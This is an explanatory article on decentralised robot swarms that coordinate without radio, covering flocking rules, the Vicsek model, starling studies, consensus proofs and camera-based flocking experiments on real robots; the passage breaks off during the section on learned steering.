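# Robot swarms that coordinate without radio, and the safety of decentralised machines

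## What is a robot swarm, and what does it mean to coordinate without radio?

A robot swarm is a group of machines whose collective behaviour arises from each member acting on local information, meaning what it can sense or pick up nearby. The members may be drones, small wheeled robots or boats. The swarm is decentralised, which means that no single machine or station decides for the whole group. Engineers took the idea from ants, termites, fish and birds, which build, forage and travel together although biologists have found no leader directing them.

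Drone groups today usually coordinate by radio. A radio link can fail, and an opponent can block it, so some engineers build groups that work without one. Each machine watches its neighbours and adjusts its own movement. Such a group keeps working where groups that rely on radio would stop coordinating, but it is also hard to predict, and hard to contact once it has set off.

### Which groups count as swarms

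The word "swarm" has no settled meaning. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) offered a broad working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. They found that experts disagree even on the minimum size, with some accepting two machines and others requiring at least 40.

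Defining a swarm by cooperation is too broad. Vega and Nowzari (2025) point out in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that a basketball team would count as a swarm. The definition might also exclude a flock of starlings evading a hawk, since each bird is only trying to save itself.

In *Swarm Robotics*, the roboticist Erol Şahin (2005) defined a swarm more narrowly. The group's behaviour must emerge from local interactions among the robots and between the robots and their surroundings. The robots should be autonomous, numerous (he thought most people would accept 10 to 20), of few types, and poor at the task when alone. They should sense and communicate only over short distances, because a channel connecting every robot tends to stop working as the group grows. He allowed one exception, a general broadcast that loads the same program onto every robot, as long as the robots do not coordinate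 through it. He offered these criteria as a measure of how swarm-like a system is, and warned against using them as a checklist.

Suppose ten drones have to search a maize field for a missing child. They could be organised in at least four quite different ways, and a newspaper might call any of these a swarm.

In the first, people fly the drones. Ten pilots steer one drone each, or one operator draws search strips on a screen and software sends each drone to its strip. The drones keep themselves level and perhaps avoid trees, but people decide where each one searches. Robert Tollast argues in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that most of what armed forces now call swarming is of this kind, with one operator controlling many platforms. He says a single operator can handle 100 today. Researchers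 at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi make a similar complaint about the "swarm robots" sold to warehouses, where one computer coordinates all the robots.

The second arrangement is the light show. A programmer works out all ten flight paths beforehand and the drones follow them. If drone 6 drops out, its strip stays unsearched because the other nine don't respond to the gap. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe their decision-making autonomy as zero because an external computer commanded each one. Some shows add a little collision avoidance, which gives each drone some awareness of the others but no influence over where the group goes.

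Thirdly, the drones could divide up the field among themselves by radio, over a mesh network. In a star-shaped network, all drones communicate through one hub, typically a mobile phone mast, and lose contact with one another if a flood disables it. In a mesh, every drone is also a relay. In the system described in *Innovation aus der Luft* (2026), a press release from the German electronics institute Fraunhofer IIS, each drone regularly broadcasts a short signal announcing its presence and keeps a table of the drones it has heard. When two drones meet, they fill in their tables, and after repeating this every few seconds each has a nearly complete picture of the network. A packet from drone 1 can then reach drone 7 by hopping through drones 2, 3 and so on. The institute's engineers have shown this in simulation and expect a prototype in 2027.

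The mesh group is certainly decentralised, but it is less clearly a swarm. Its relays let distant drones exchange messages through a chain of short links. If all ten drones use these links to keep a common map and divide the field from it, they are no longer acting on local information. By Şahin's criteria, that makes them less swarm-like than ten drones that listen only to their immediate neighbours. "Decentralised team" would be more exact, though many engineers would call the group a swarm and not be badly wrong.

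In the last arrangement, each drone follows a few local rules, such as keeping a set distance from its nearest neighbours and turning towards ground where it sees no other drone. Nobody assigns the strips, so the coverage of the field results from all ten drones applying these rules at once. This is a swarm in the narrow sense. Flocking models describe how such rules can hold a group together.

Somebody watching from the edge of the field could not reliably tell these arrangements apart. Vega and Nowzari illustrate this with six dots moving evenly round a circle. The dots might be painted on one turning disc, drift in a current, or follow a controller designed to produce circles. They might also be six simple robots, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is in front of it. Each robot turns one way if there is one and the other way if not. The paths could look the same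 in every case, so on their account, whether a group is a swarm depends on the process behind the movement. The starlings pass this test, but the light show fails because its drones have no agency of their own and because something outside the group directs them.

### Two questions that people run together

"Decentralised" and "without radio" are separate properties, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. A swarm is decentralised if no single point decides for the whole group. It coordinates without radio if no messages have to pass while the group is working. A swarm can have both properties, either one or neither, and the ten drones could be set up in any of these four ways.

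| | Messages pass during the search | No messages pass during the search |
|---|---|---|
| **One point decides for all** | An operator or a central computer sends each drone to its strip and receives its reports | Each drone follows a flight path that a programmer loaded before take-off |
| **Decentralised** | The drones agree over a mesh network who takes which strip | Each drone watches its neighbours and follows local rules |

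A light show belongs on the left of the top row instead of the right if its computer sends the flight commands during the performance. Its control is equally central in either case.

Real systems do not always fit neatly into these categories. The five drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) exchanged no information. Each carried a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances all round, and followed behaviour acquired through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Only one drone had the destination. The other four could not identify it as the leader, but they reached the destination with it by staying with the group and avoiding obstacles. Vega and Nowzari, who rule out designated leaders, would presumably not call this a swarm. It still fits the bottom right of the table better than anywhere else, since each follower determined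 its own movements from what it sensed.

A system can also be decentralised in some layers and centralised in another. *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) separates computation, communication and operation, any of which may be centralised. Ten drones might plan their own paths but get their positions from a single tracking camera. Satellite navigation creates a similar dependence, and its signals arrive by radio, so a drone that never transmits may still get lost if someone jams them. The five LiDAR drones also flew without satellite navigation.

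The term "distributed" is also ambiguous. Some engineers use it to mean decentralised. Others, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain, use it to mean that the work is divided up. In that sense, a system can be both distributed and centralised, with a coordinator that receives the order and assigns the parts of the task.

### Ways to coordinate without radio

Robots without radio can still send each other messages, for example by light or sound. Sending a message meant for another machine, by radio or any other means, is explicit communication. In implicit coordination, machines adjust to what they see others do, without any of them sending a message. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether a machine did something so that another would read it.

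The simplest implicit method is to watch neighbours. A fish in a shoal turns because the fish beside it turned, and a drone with a camera or laser scanner can do the same. The neighbour does not have to cooperate or even have working electronics.

But movement can also carry coded messages. In *Swarm sign language*, Rey, Moras and colleagues (2026) gave drones an alphabet of nine flown shapes, including squares, circles and spirals, which a second drone reads through its camera. The shape's size and the tilt of the plane it is flown in add meaning. In their example, a square stands for "let's take the corridor", its size for "second", and the direction it faces for "right". Signalling this way is slow, since a single shape takes between 3 and 12 seconds to fly. On computer-generated flights, their decoder scored about 91 out of 100 at naming the shape, on a measure that penalises both misses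 and false identifications. They intend the system as a backup for when the usual channels are unusable.

Robots can send messages without radio by using flashing lamps, coded infrared beams, chirps or tones. They can also use the same hardware to sense each other without sending a message. For example, a robot can bounce infrared off its neighbour to measure the gap between them, or steer away from the noise of another robot's motors.

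Communication by touch is mostly implicit. Şahin describes ants dragging large prey home. Each ant grips the prey and pulls, apparently at random, and feels the others' pulls through the prey's body. Two robots carrying a plank could coordinate in the same way. If their designer had them tug twice for "stop", the tugs would be explicit signals.

Marks in the surroundings are the hardest to classify. Stigmergy is coordination through changes that agents make in their surroundings. The standard example is the scent trail that leads ants to food, which is not addressed to any particular ant and affects whichever one comes by later. When a mark is a by-product of the work, like a strip of flattened maize that shows where a ground robot has already been, it doesn't seem to be a message. A coloured marker dropped to label the strip as searched is much closer to one. Robots have trouble leaving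 either kind of mark because their usual signals, light and sound, disappear at once, while scent stays. Şahin suggested placing small electronic markers in the environment, or having some robots stop moving and serve as signposts for the rest.

Robots that share a plan can coordinate without sending signals, just as players running the same play can guess where a teammate will be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli class this, along with observation, as implicit communication. If ten drones all carry the same rule for dividing a field, drone 4 can work out where drone 5 should be, though it will be wrong if drone 5 has crashed.

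### Why designers give up radio, and what they lose

The reason most often given for coordinating without radio is jamming, which means drowning a radio link or satellite-navigation signal in noise. A group that needs its link is only as dependable as that link. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list jamming, hacking (breaking in) and spoofing (sending false signals) among the weaknesses of explicit communication in military settings.

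Even without an enemy jamming them, drones that transmit close together on the same frequencies garble one another's signals. Bandwidth, the amount of data a channel can carry each second, also gets scarce as the group grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a scheme that keeps every drone in touch with every other soon fills the channel. Relaying orders through a chain of lead drones reduces the traffic but takes longer in a bigger group.

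A transmitter also reveals its position to anyone with suitable receivers. Rey and colleagues have this in mind when they write about groups that need stealth. Radio may also fail over long distances or under water, which ordinary radio barely penetrates.

These reasons are stronger in some settings than in others. Better software has already reduced the problem of colliding signals, according to Tollast, and a mesh network can work without a phone mast. Those fixes are probably enough for a civilian search party, which would have little reason to give up a working radio. Avoiding radio entirely makes most sense where somebody is jamming or listening, or where the signal cannot get through.

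Suppose drone 3 finds the child in the maize field. Over a mesh network, the other nine drones could have the position within seconds, and so could the rescuers if the network reached them. Without any link, drone 3 can circle the spot, but this helps only neighbours that can see it and have a rule for what circling means. Drone 9 keeps searching because a row of trees blocks its view.

The drones also have no shared map, so two may cover the same strip an hour apart while another strip goes unvisited. They send no status reports, so the crew learns that drone 6 had a flat battery only when it fails to come back. Fraunhofer IIS warns that a group that loses its hub can no longer search cooperatively, which is true if the group was built around the hub. A group that relies on local sensing would keep some cooperation, mainly spacing and collision avoidance, but lose whatever depends on information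 about things out of sight.

The third loss is the channel for human orders. With a human in the loop, a machine waits for a person to approve an action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody is able to approve or stop the action. CODE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, had a human in the loop. Its aircraft proposed actions, and a supervisor approved them, rejected them or asked for more data.

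The phrases describe particular actions better than whole machines. A search drone may avoid branches with nobody in the loop but still wait for a person's approval before it drops a rescue kit beside the child. People need a communication link to give that approval or to intervene, so a swarm without one is also difficult to recall. They can still choose the rules before launch and limit where and for how long the drones fly. When American Air Force planners tested 103 small drones that worked out their own paths in the air, they first asked for a flight plan for each drone. They had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace for all of them.

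## How can simple local rules make a group move together?

The best-known rules for moving as a group came from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting a path for each one, which was slow and made collisions hard to avoid. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), he described simulated birds, or "boids", that steered by what was near them. Although he had written rules only for the individual boid, the boids flocked, moving as a group with similar headings and without colliding.

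### Three rules for a flock

Each boid follows three rules. Separation steers it away from flockmates that are too close. Alignment matches its speed and heading to those of nearby flockmates. Cohesion steers it towards their average position. Leaving out a rule is the easiest way to see what it contributes.

Without the separation rule, the boids would bunch up until they hit one another, because cohesion pulls them together and alignment only preserves the gaps they already have.

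Reynolds called alignment a predictive version of collision avoidance, because two boids with the same velocity cannot close on each other. Without it, a boid could avoid its neighbours only after the gap had begun to shrink. *Shepherding UAV Swarm with Action Prediction Based on Movement Constraints* (2026) explains that alignment also spreads a change of motion quickly, so the whole group can move off together. Designers may not have to make alignment an explicit goal, however. In *EvoFlock* (2026), an evolutionary program tuned a flocking model, scoring the distance between neighbours but not alignment, and the boids aligned anyway. This result concerns only the goal given to the program, so it doesn't show that a flock can do without the alignment rule.

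Without cohesion, the group drifts apart. Two drones flying at 10 metres per second on headings 2 degrees apart separate by about 20 metres every minute. *Exact solutions of the harmonically confined Vicsek model* (2024) notes that simulated particles that only align escape to infinity unless some boundary or attraction holds them.

The word "nearby" matters in all three rules. In an earlier version, Reynolds attracted every boid to the centre of the whole flock, and a scattered flock rushed to that point all at once. Local cohesion has little effect on a boid deep inside the flock, because it has neighbours on every side, but it turns a boid at the edge inwards. The flock can also split to pass an obstacle, because each boid needs to stay close only to the flockmates around it.

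The rules often conflict. Each one produces an acceleration, and Reynolds at first took a weighted average of them. This usually worked, but two opposite accelerations could cancel out and let the boid fly straight into an obstacle. He then ranked the rules, with separation first, alignment second and cohesion last. The boid adds the accelerations in that order until it reaches its maximum, so in an emergency cohesion may have no effect.

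His boids read one another's exact positions from the program's database, but a robot has to estimate its neighbours' positions from its own sensors, which make errors.

### The Vicsek model

Reynolds admitted that the success of his flocks was difficult to measure objectively. Physicists found a way to measure it by studying something much simpler. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only a form of alignment and added random error. Their agents are points on a flat square, all moving at the same constant speed. An agent that leaves by one edge re-enters at the opposite edge, so none can get lost. At each step, every agent takes the average direction of all agents within a distance r, itself included, and adds an error:

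θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θᵢ(t + 1) is the new heading of agent i, and ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction of the agents within distance r of it at the previous step. The error Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2, with every value equally likely, so η (the Greek letter eta) sets the amount of noise. All agents update at the same time.

If each heading is drawn as an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are laid tip to tail, the average direction points from the start of the chain to its end. The tangent of the average angle is the average sine of the headings divided by their average cosine. If the arrows cancel exactly, as they do for two agents moving in opposite directions, there is no average direction. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* suggests, among other remedies, that each agent then keep its old heading.

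The same chain of arrows gives the order parameter, a number from 0 to 1 that says how closely the headings in a group agree. It is the distance from the start of the chain to its end, divided by the number of agents:

φ = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

where u₁ to u_N are the arrows. If all the agents have the same heading, φ is 1. If the headings cancel, it is 0. Small groups rarely score 0 by chance, and ten drones with random headings would average nearly 0.3.

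Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, with no noise. If all three see one another, they calculate the same average and agree after one step. If A and C are too far apart to see each other, they each average their own heading with B's, while B still averages all three.

| | A | B | C | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 30° | 90° | 0.80 |
| One step, all in view | 39° | 39° | 39° | 1.00 |
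| One step, A and C out of each other's view | 15° | 39° | 60° | 0.95 |
| A second step, A and C still out of view | 27° | 38° | 49° | 0.99 |

A and C never see each other, but their headings still approach one another because B passes on the influence of each.

Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 agents to test how noise and density affect their movement. When the agents were sparse and the noise low, they formed small groups that moved in different directions. When they were dense but could err by up to 57 degrees either way, they moved almost at random. When they were dense and erred by at most 3 degrees, nearly all of them moved in one direction, which the rule did not specify. In larger groups too, lowering the noise at a fixed density raised the order parameter from near 0 to near 1. Raising the density at a fixed noise also increased it.

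The errors of different agents are independent, so they partly cancel when an agent averages over its neighbours. The remaining error is smaller when there are more neighbours or less noise. Agents also meet new neighbours as they move, which spreads agreement well beyond the distance r. Vicsek and colleagues estimated that, at a density that gives each agent only one or two neighbours on average, a very large group starts to align once η falls below about 2.9 radians, which still allows errors of up to 83 degrees either way.

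Physicists disagree about whether the change is gradual. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that it was. According to *Banded phases in topological flocks* (2024), order appears abruptly when agents follow everyone within a fixed distance, and dense bands of aligned agents move through a sparse, disordered background. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* found that the answer depends on how the noise enters the rule. In the simulations in *Generalized particle systems* (2026), the change became sharper as the number of agents rose from 256 to 4,096, but the results could not establish whether it was gradual or abrupt. An engineer would prefer a gradual change, because falling order would then give some warning before worsening sensor errors broke up the formation. With only a few dozen machines, the change would probably look gradual in either case.

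### How many neighbours a starling follows

Vicsek's agents follow everyone within a fixed distance, which physicists call a metric rule. Under a topological rule, each agent instead follows a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues tested which rule starlings use, and they reported the results in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007; published in a journal in 2008).

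They photographed flocks over Rome's Termini station from a museum terrace, using cameras 25 metres apart that took ten pictures a second for up to eight seconds. They matched each bird across the pictures to work out its position in three dimensions, for flocks of up to 2,600 birds.

A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely directly ahead or behind. Birds that ignored one another would show no such pattern, so researchers took it as a sign of interaction. They then looked at the second-nearest neighbour, the third and so on, and the pattern faded out between the sixth and the seventh.

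The flocks differed enough in density to tell the two rules apart. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. Each bird followed about six or seven neighbours, with practically no correlation between that number and spacing. Under a metric rule, birds in dense flocks should follow many more neighbours than birds in sparse ones. The distance over which birds interacted grew as the flock spread out, and spacing accounted for 78% of the variation in that distance.

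Ballerini and colleagues say this proves a topological rule, which is a little strong for ten flocks. They had recorded about 500 flocking events, but most were too far away, partly out of frame or in poor light. They also selected for sharp-edged flocks of more than 400 birds, and left out the densest ones because their software could not match the birds. They inferred the rule from where birds flew, without measuring how one bird responded when another turned. But the review *Emergence* (2025) reports that the physicist William Bialek and his collaborators later confirmed the finding with a different statistical method.

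A topological rule may help a flock survive an attack. Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator approaching 200 birds that followed either everyone within a fixed distance (the metric rule) or their three nearest neighbours (the topological rule). The metric flocks most often broke into five pieces, while the topological flocks usually stayed whole. Lone birds made up 43% of the resulting pieces under the metric rule and 5% under the topological one. Birds following the metric rule stop responding to each other once the gap between them exceeds the fixed distance, but a bird following the topological rule still has neighbours to follow if it drifts away. Kumar and De (2021), in *Flocking*, also found that the topological rule produced order more effectively in simulations of open space. Under either rule, the group aligned only when the distance or number of neighbours reached a minimum.

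A drone can follow six neighbours, as starlings do, only if its sensors can detect all six.

### When agreement is certain

Simulations show only that a group aligned in the runs that were tried. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that a group must align under a certain condition. They left out the noise and averaged headings as plain numbers, so A, B and C would agree on 40 degrees instead of 39. This method fails near 0 degrees because headings of 350 and 10 average to 180, which is nearly opposite to both.

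Their condition concerns which agents are neighbours over time. Each step can be drawn with a dot for each agent and a line between any two neighbours. The agents are "linked together" over a period of several steps if laying the drawings for those steps on top of one another joins all the dots into one network. The proof shows that all headings converge on a single value if time can be divided into consecutive periods of this kind, none longer than some fixed limit.

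A group can align even if its members are never all connected at the same moment. Suppose A and B are neighbours on odd steps, and B and C are neighbours on even steps. The headings again start at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. On the first step, A and B both turn to 15. On the second, B and C average 15 and 90 and both turn to 52.5. After five steps, all three headings are within 5 degrees of each other.

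The theorem guarantees that the agents will agree on a heading, but not which one. The final heading depends on the starting headings and on which agents met along the way, so the ten drones searching the maize field could all agree on a heading that takes them out of the field and towards the motorway.

It also assumes which agents are linked. Jadbabaie and colleagues did not derive the links from the agents' positions, because that would have made the analysis too difficult. An agent that starts too far from the rest may never acquire a neighbour, and agents that only align may drift out of range. Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2003), in *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents, Part I*, added attraction and repulsion, and showed that the group then stays together without collisions, provided each agent keeps the same neighbours throughout. That condition is hard to arrange in flight.

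### Steering by a few

If a group can agree on any direction, a few members may be able to choose it. Jadbabaie and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which a single agent never changes its heading. All the others eventually adopt that heading, provided they are linked to this leader often enough, directly or through neighbours. They treat the leader like any other neighbour, so they do not need to recognise it.

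In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005) studied a less stubborn kind of leader. Their simulated animals first avoid any neighbour closer than one unit of distance. If none is that close, they move towards and align with neighbours within six units. A few informed members also have a preferred direction, such as the way to food. Each informed member multiplies its preferred direction by a weight ω (omega) and adds the result to the direction it gets from its neighbours. At ω = 0 it ignores its own information, and at ω = 1 it gives both directions equal weight. The other members cannot tell which members are informed, or whether any are.

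The group still went the right way, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members. The informed animals in the simulation tended to end up at the front. Similarly, about 5% of a real honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. The five LiDAR drones described earlier, only one of which had the destination, relied on much the same effect.

Couzin and colleagues tested groups of 50 with 1, 5, 10 or 25 informed members. The weight ω mattered most when there were five informed members. Raising it made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up, presumably because the informed members moved ahead of the rest.

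They also tested disagreement in groups of 100, with five members preferring one direction and five another. When the two directions were close, the group went between them, and when they were far apart, it picked one at random. With six members against five and directions far enough apart, the group usually followed the six, even though the other 89 had no preference and none of the animals could count how many preferred each direction. The informed members could also adjust the weight they gave their preferred direction, raising it when they were already moving within about 20 degrees of that direction and lowering it otherwise. With that feedback, the group chose one side even when the two directions were closer together.

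### How the rules fail

A group can follow all three of Reynolds's rules and still split into subgroups that move in different directions, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes. *Flocking of Multi-agent Dynamical Systems Based on Pseudo-leader Mechanism* (2009) reports that splitting is most likely in large groups with arbitrary starting positions. One remedy is a virtual leader, an imaginary moving point that every agent steers towards. In the basic version, every agent must have the point's position and velocity, so the group relies on a shared input that local rules were meant to avoid. Later versions worked with only some agents having this information.

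The order parameter can miss a split in the swarm, because two halves flying north a kilometre apart still score a perfect 1. *Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory* (Beuria, 2026) therefore also measures the fraction of the swarm in its largest connected cluster.

Drones can collide even with a separation rule, because their speed and acceleration are limited. *Shepherding UAV Swarm with Action Prediction Based on Movement Constraints* warns that a rule that prevents every collision in theory may require a turn that the drone cannot make in time. Cohesion can also cause crashes. *GO-Flock* (2025) simulated six drones meeting an obstacle 2.5 metres across. With obstacle avoidance switched off, cohesion pulled drones on either side of the obstacle toward each other and into it.

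Delay makes this worse. In the Vicsek model, every member updates at once, but Reynolds noted that a turn in a real flock starts with one bird and spreads. Suppose ten drones fly in a line at 10 metres per second, and each needs 0.2 seconds to respond to the one ahead. The last drone starts turning 1.8 seconds after the first, having flown another 18 metres in the old direction. In birds, a turn crosses the flock about three times faster than startle reactions would allow. The biologist Wayne Potts proposed that birds see the wave coming and time their own turn to meet it, which a drone that responds only to its closest neighbours cannot do.

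The mechanism that lets a few members steer the group also causes the last failure. Followers cannot tell whether a neighbour is informed or wrong. A drone whose steering has jammed on one heading behaves exactly like the fixed leader in the proof by Jadbabaie and colleagues, and the other drones would turn to the same heading if they stayed linked to it.

Having many members gives a group some protection against bad information. When Couzin and colleagues set ten well-informed members against ten with unreliable information, the group could pick the more accurate side. But the unreliable members each erred by a different random angle, so they pulled in different directions. If somebody loaded the same wrong destination into all ten, they would all head for it, and the uninformed members could not tell them from ten that were right.

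## How does a machine coordinate with neighbours it can only see?

A drone that carries only cameras has to work out its neighbours' positions and headings from images, or follow rules that do without them.

### What a camera measures

An image shows a neighbour's direction and apparent size. Direction is easier to measure, because each pixel corresponds to a fixed line of sight and a neighbour's position in the image therefore gives its bearing at any distance.

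Distance has to come from apparent size, the angle that the neighbour fills in the view. A machine of true size s at distance d fills an angle θ (theta) of roughly s/d, measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). Turned round, this gives the distance:

d ≈ s / θ

A drone 0.3 metres across that spans 0.06 radians of a camera's view, or about 3.4 degrees, is about 5 metres away. The calculation works only if the assumed size is correct. A drone twice as large at 10 metres spans the same angle, so a program set for a width of 0.3 metres would place it at 5 metres.

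The estimate also gets worse quickly with distance. If the measured angle is off by a small amount Δθ, the distance is off by about s/θ² times that amount, which is the slope of the formula above. Replacing θ with s/d gives

Δd ≈ (d² / s) × Δθ

so the error grows with the square of the distance. For the same 0.3-metre drone and an angular error of 0.001 radian, it is about 8 centimetres at 5 metres and 1.3 metres at 20 metres. At 20 metres the drone fills only a quarter of the angle, so the same slip is four times as large a share of it, and that share applies to a distance four times as long.

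Two images taken a moment apart also show how a neighbour is moving. If its bearing shifts, it is moving sideways relative to the camera, and if it looks larger, it is getting closer. Dividing its apparent size by the rate of growth gives the time to a collision, even if its true size is unknown. A drone whose apparent width is 0.03 radians and growing by 0.003 radians per second will arrive in about ten seconds if it keeps its course and speed. The observer's own turning also shifts everything in the image, so its software has to subtract that shift first.

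A neighbour's heading is harder to determine. A drone with four rotors looks much the same from several sides, and a robot watching it has to estimate its velocity from a series of uncertain positions. Alignment is therefore the hardest of Reynolds's three rules for a robot with only a camera to follow, and two of the three experiments described next left it out.

### Three methods on real robots

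A robot can find each neighbour in its camera images and track its position, as drones did in Schilling, Schiano and Floreano (2020), *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments*. It can also steer by which parts of its view other robots fill, without estimating their positions, as wheeled robots did in Mezey, Bastien and colleagues (2024), *Purely vision-based collective movement of robots*. A third method is to have the robot's rule learned rather than written by hand. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to turn images into movement commands and tried it on four-legged robots.

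None of these robots sent one another messages, but all of them had some input besides their cameras.

| | Drones (Schilling and colleagues) | Wheeled robots (Mezey and colleagues) | Four-legged robots (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | 3 | 10 | Up to 6 |
| **Setting** | Outdoors, 2 m above the ground | Walled arena, 9 m by 6 m | Forest, narrow bridge, pavilion, narrow gap, cluttered room |
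| **Cameras** | Four, covering every side | One, covering roughly the front half | One depth camera facing forward |
| **Other inputs** | A shared list of waypoints | Infrared sensors for walls and near collisions | A separate goal for each robot |
| **Used only to record the results** | Satellite positions | Motion capture (fixed cameras that follow reflective markers) | Video |

### Tracking each neighbour

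The drones in the outdoor experiment first had to recognise one another. Each passed its four images to a neural network that draws a box around any drone in view. Schilling and colleagues trained the network on nearly 10,000 pictures in which the drone was already boxed. To avoid drawing the boxes by hand, they put a camera on a tripod, flew a drone in front of it, and had software box whatever moved.

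Software on board then turned each box into a bearing and a distance, using a more exact version of s/θ:

d = (l/2) / tan α + l/2

Here l is the drone's size and α (alpha) is the angle between the centre of the box and its edge. The last term corrects for the visible face of the drone being nearer than its centre. In an indoor test, bearings were accurate to about a degree across the whole view, while distance errors grew as the other drone moved away. An angular error of 0.001 radian would have been optimistic for these cameras, whose view was so wide that one pixel covered about 0.0055 radians at the resolution the network used. If the box were one pixel too wide, the estimated distance to a 0.3-metre machine 5 metres away would be wrong by nearly half a metre.

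The detector can also draw a box where there is no drone, or briefly miss a real one. The tracking software therefore kept an estimate of each neighbour's position and velocity. Before each new set of images, it projected the estimate forward in time, allowing for the observer's own motion. It then corrected the estimate with the new sighting, giving less weight to distances measured from far away. If no later image confirmed a sighting, the software gradually dropped the estimate.

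The steering rule combined separation, cohesion and a pull towards the next waypoint. It had no alignment term, and the drones flew in the same direction only because they all had the same list of waypoints. To follow the list, a drone must also keep track of its own position, which it cannot get by watching its neighbours.

The drones flew at no more than 0.5 metres per second, less than half walking pace. They flew back and forth along a line, around a square and around a circle, each about 10 metres across, and stayed about 2.4 metres apart on average. The closest approaches were 1.82 metres on the line, 1.45 on the square and 1.37 on the circle, where the closely spaced waypoints brought the drones nearer to each other. None collided in 30 minutes of recorded flight.

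The tracker compensated for most of the network's mistakes. The network missed drones that were far away or in front of the team's equipment table. It also mistook objects with many thin lines for drones, whose frames look similar. Most of these false sightings lasted for only one image, and the tracker rejected them. A few lasted longer and produced a neighbour that did not exist, but this caused no collision.

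The flights are good evidence that the method works for three slow drones in one place. Schilling and colleagues call them a minimal validation. They had simulated up to ten drones, but found it hard to simulate missed and false detections realistically, because these depend heavily on the background and the light.

### Steering by how the view is filled

Mezey and colleagues wanted to avoid using positions altogether. They used a model that Renaud Bastien and Pawel Romanczuk published in 2020, which reduces everything a robot sees to a strip around the horizon. The strip is 1 wherever another robot fills the view and 0 everywhere else. Two robots that overlap in the view appear as a single wider patch.

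Each patch has two effects. Its width pushes the robot away, and its two edges pull the robot closer. A distant neighbour makes a narrow patch, so the edges win. A close neighbour makes a wide patch, so the width wins. The change in speed is

γ(v₀ − v) + α₀ ∫ [ −V(φ) + α₁ (∂V/∂φ)² ] cos φ dφ

The first term returns the robot to its preferred speed v₀ when it sees nobody. In the second term, V(φ) is the value of the strip at angle φ (phi), measured from straight ahead. Its rate of change, ∂V/∂φ, is zero except at the edges of patches. The constant α₀ sets how strongly the robot reacts, and α₁ sets how much weight the edges get. Because cos φ is positive in front and negative behind, the robot speeds up when pulled towards a robot ahead and slows down when pulled towards one behind, which lets that robot catch up. Turning follows the same formula with sin φ in place of cos φ, because the sign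 of sin φ differs between left and right.

If one neighbour is straight ahead and its patch reaches an angle w to either side, the width contributes −2 sin w and the edges, counting each as 1, contribute 2α₁ cos w. The two cancel when tan w equals α₁. If α₁ is 0.1, they cancel when the patch is about 11 degrees wide, which means the neighbour is about five times its own width away. The robot speeds up when the patch is only 4 degrees wide and brakes when it is 40 degrees wide, so it keeps its distance without calculating it.

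The formula does not use neighbours' headings, yet both the simulated group and the physical robots aligned. The robots needed no memory and did not have to tell one neighbour from another. But they could not distinguish a large robot far away from a small one nearby. Overlaps in a robot's view also distort its response, because merging two patches removes two edges and weakens the pull.

A neural network still had to find the robots in the image five times a second. When the ten robots reacted moderately to one another, in both speed and turning, they usually travelled as one aligned group with few near collisions. When they reacted weakly, they changed course too slowly and had more near collisions. When they reacted too strongly, they turned so far that they lost sight of one another, and some reversed in a direction their cameras did not cover. The best turning strength was well above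 what the simulations had suggested, probably because real robots cannot turn as sharply as simulated ones.

Mezey and colleagues recorded more than 30 hours, far more than the drone experiment, but under favourable conditions. The robots started out aligned. A 40-centimetre outer wall hid most of the room to prevent false detections, though the network still sometimes mistook curtains or reflections for robots. The analysis excluded every moment when any robot was turning away from a wall. The infrared sensors also overrode the camera whenever something came too close, so the robots did not rely on vision alone to avoid crashes.

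Each robot's inability to see behind itself had a large effect on the group. In simulations with a quarter of the view missing, an agent that lost sight of the others would sometimes leave, and the rest followed it. This made the group more aligned under some settings, even though the agent in front could not see any neighbours. With half the view missing, the group split more often, and the smaller groups had trouble rejoining because those in front could not see those behind. The real robots also had only about half of their view, but they rarely split. One robot that had turned the wrong way at a wall rejoined the group once it could see the others again.

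### Learning to steer from images

The four-legged robots had no written rule for keeping their distance. Their depth cameras measured the distance to whatever each pixel showed, so the robots did not need to calculate distance from size. Their neural network took in a coarse depth image, 16 pixels by 12, along with the robot's own speed and the direction to its goal, and output a velocity. It also kept some information from one image to the next, so it could respond to how things were moving.

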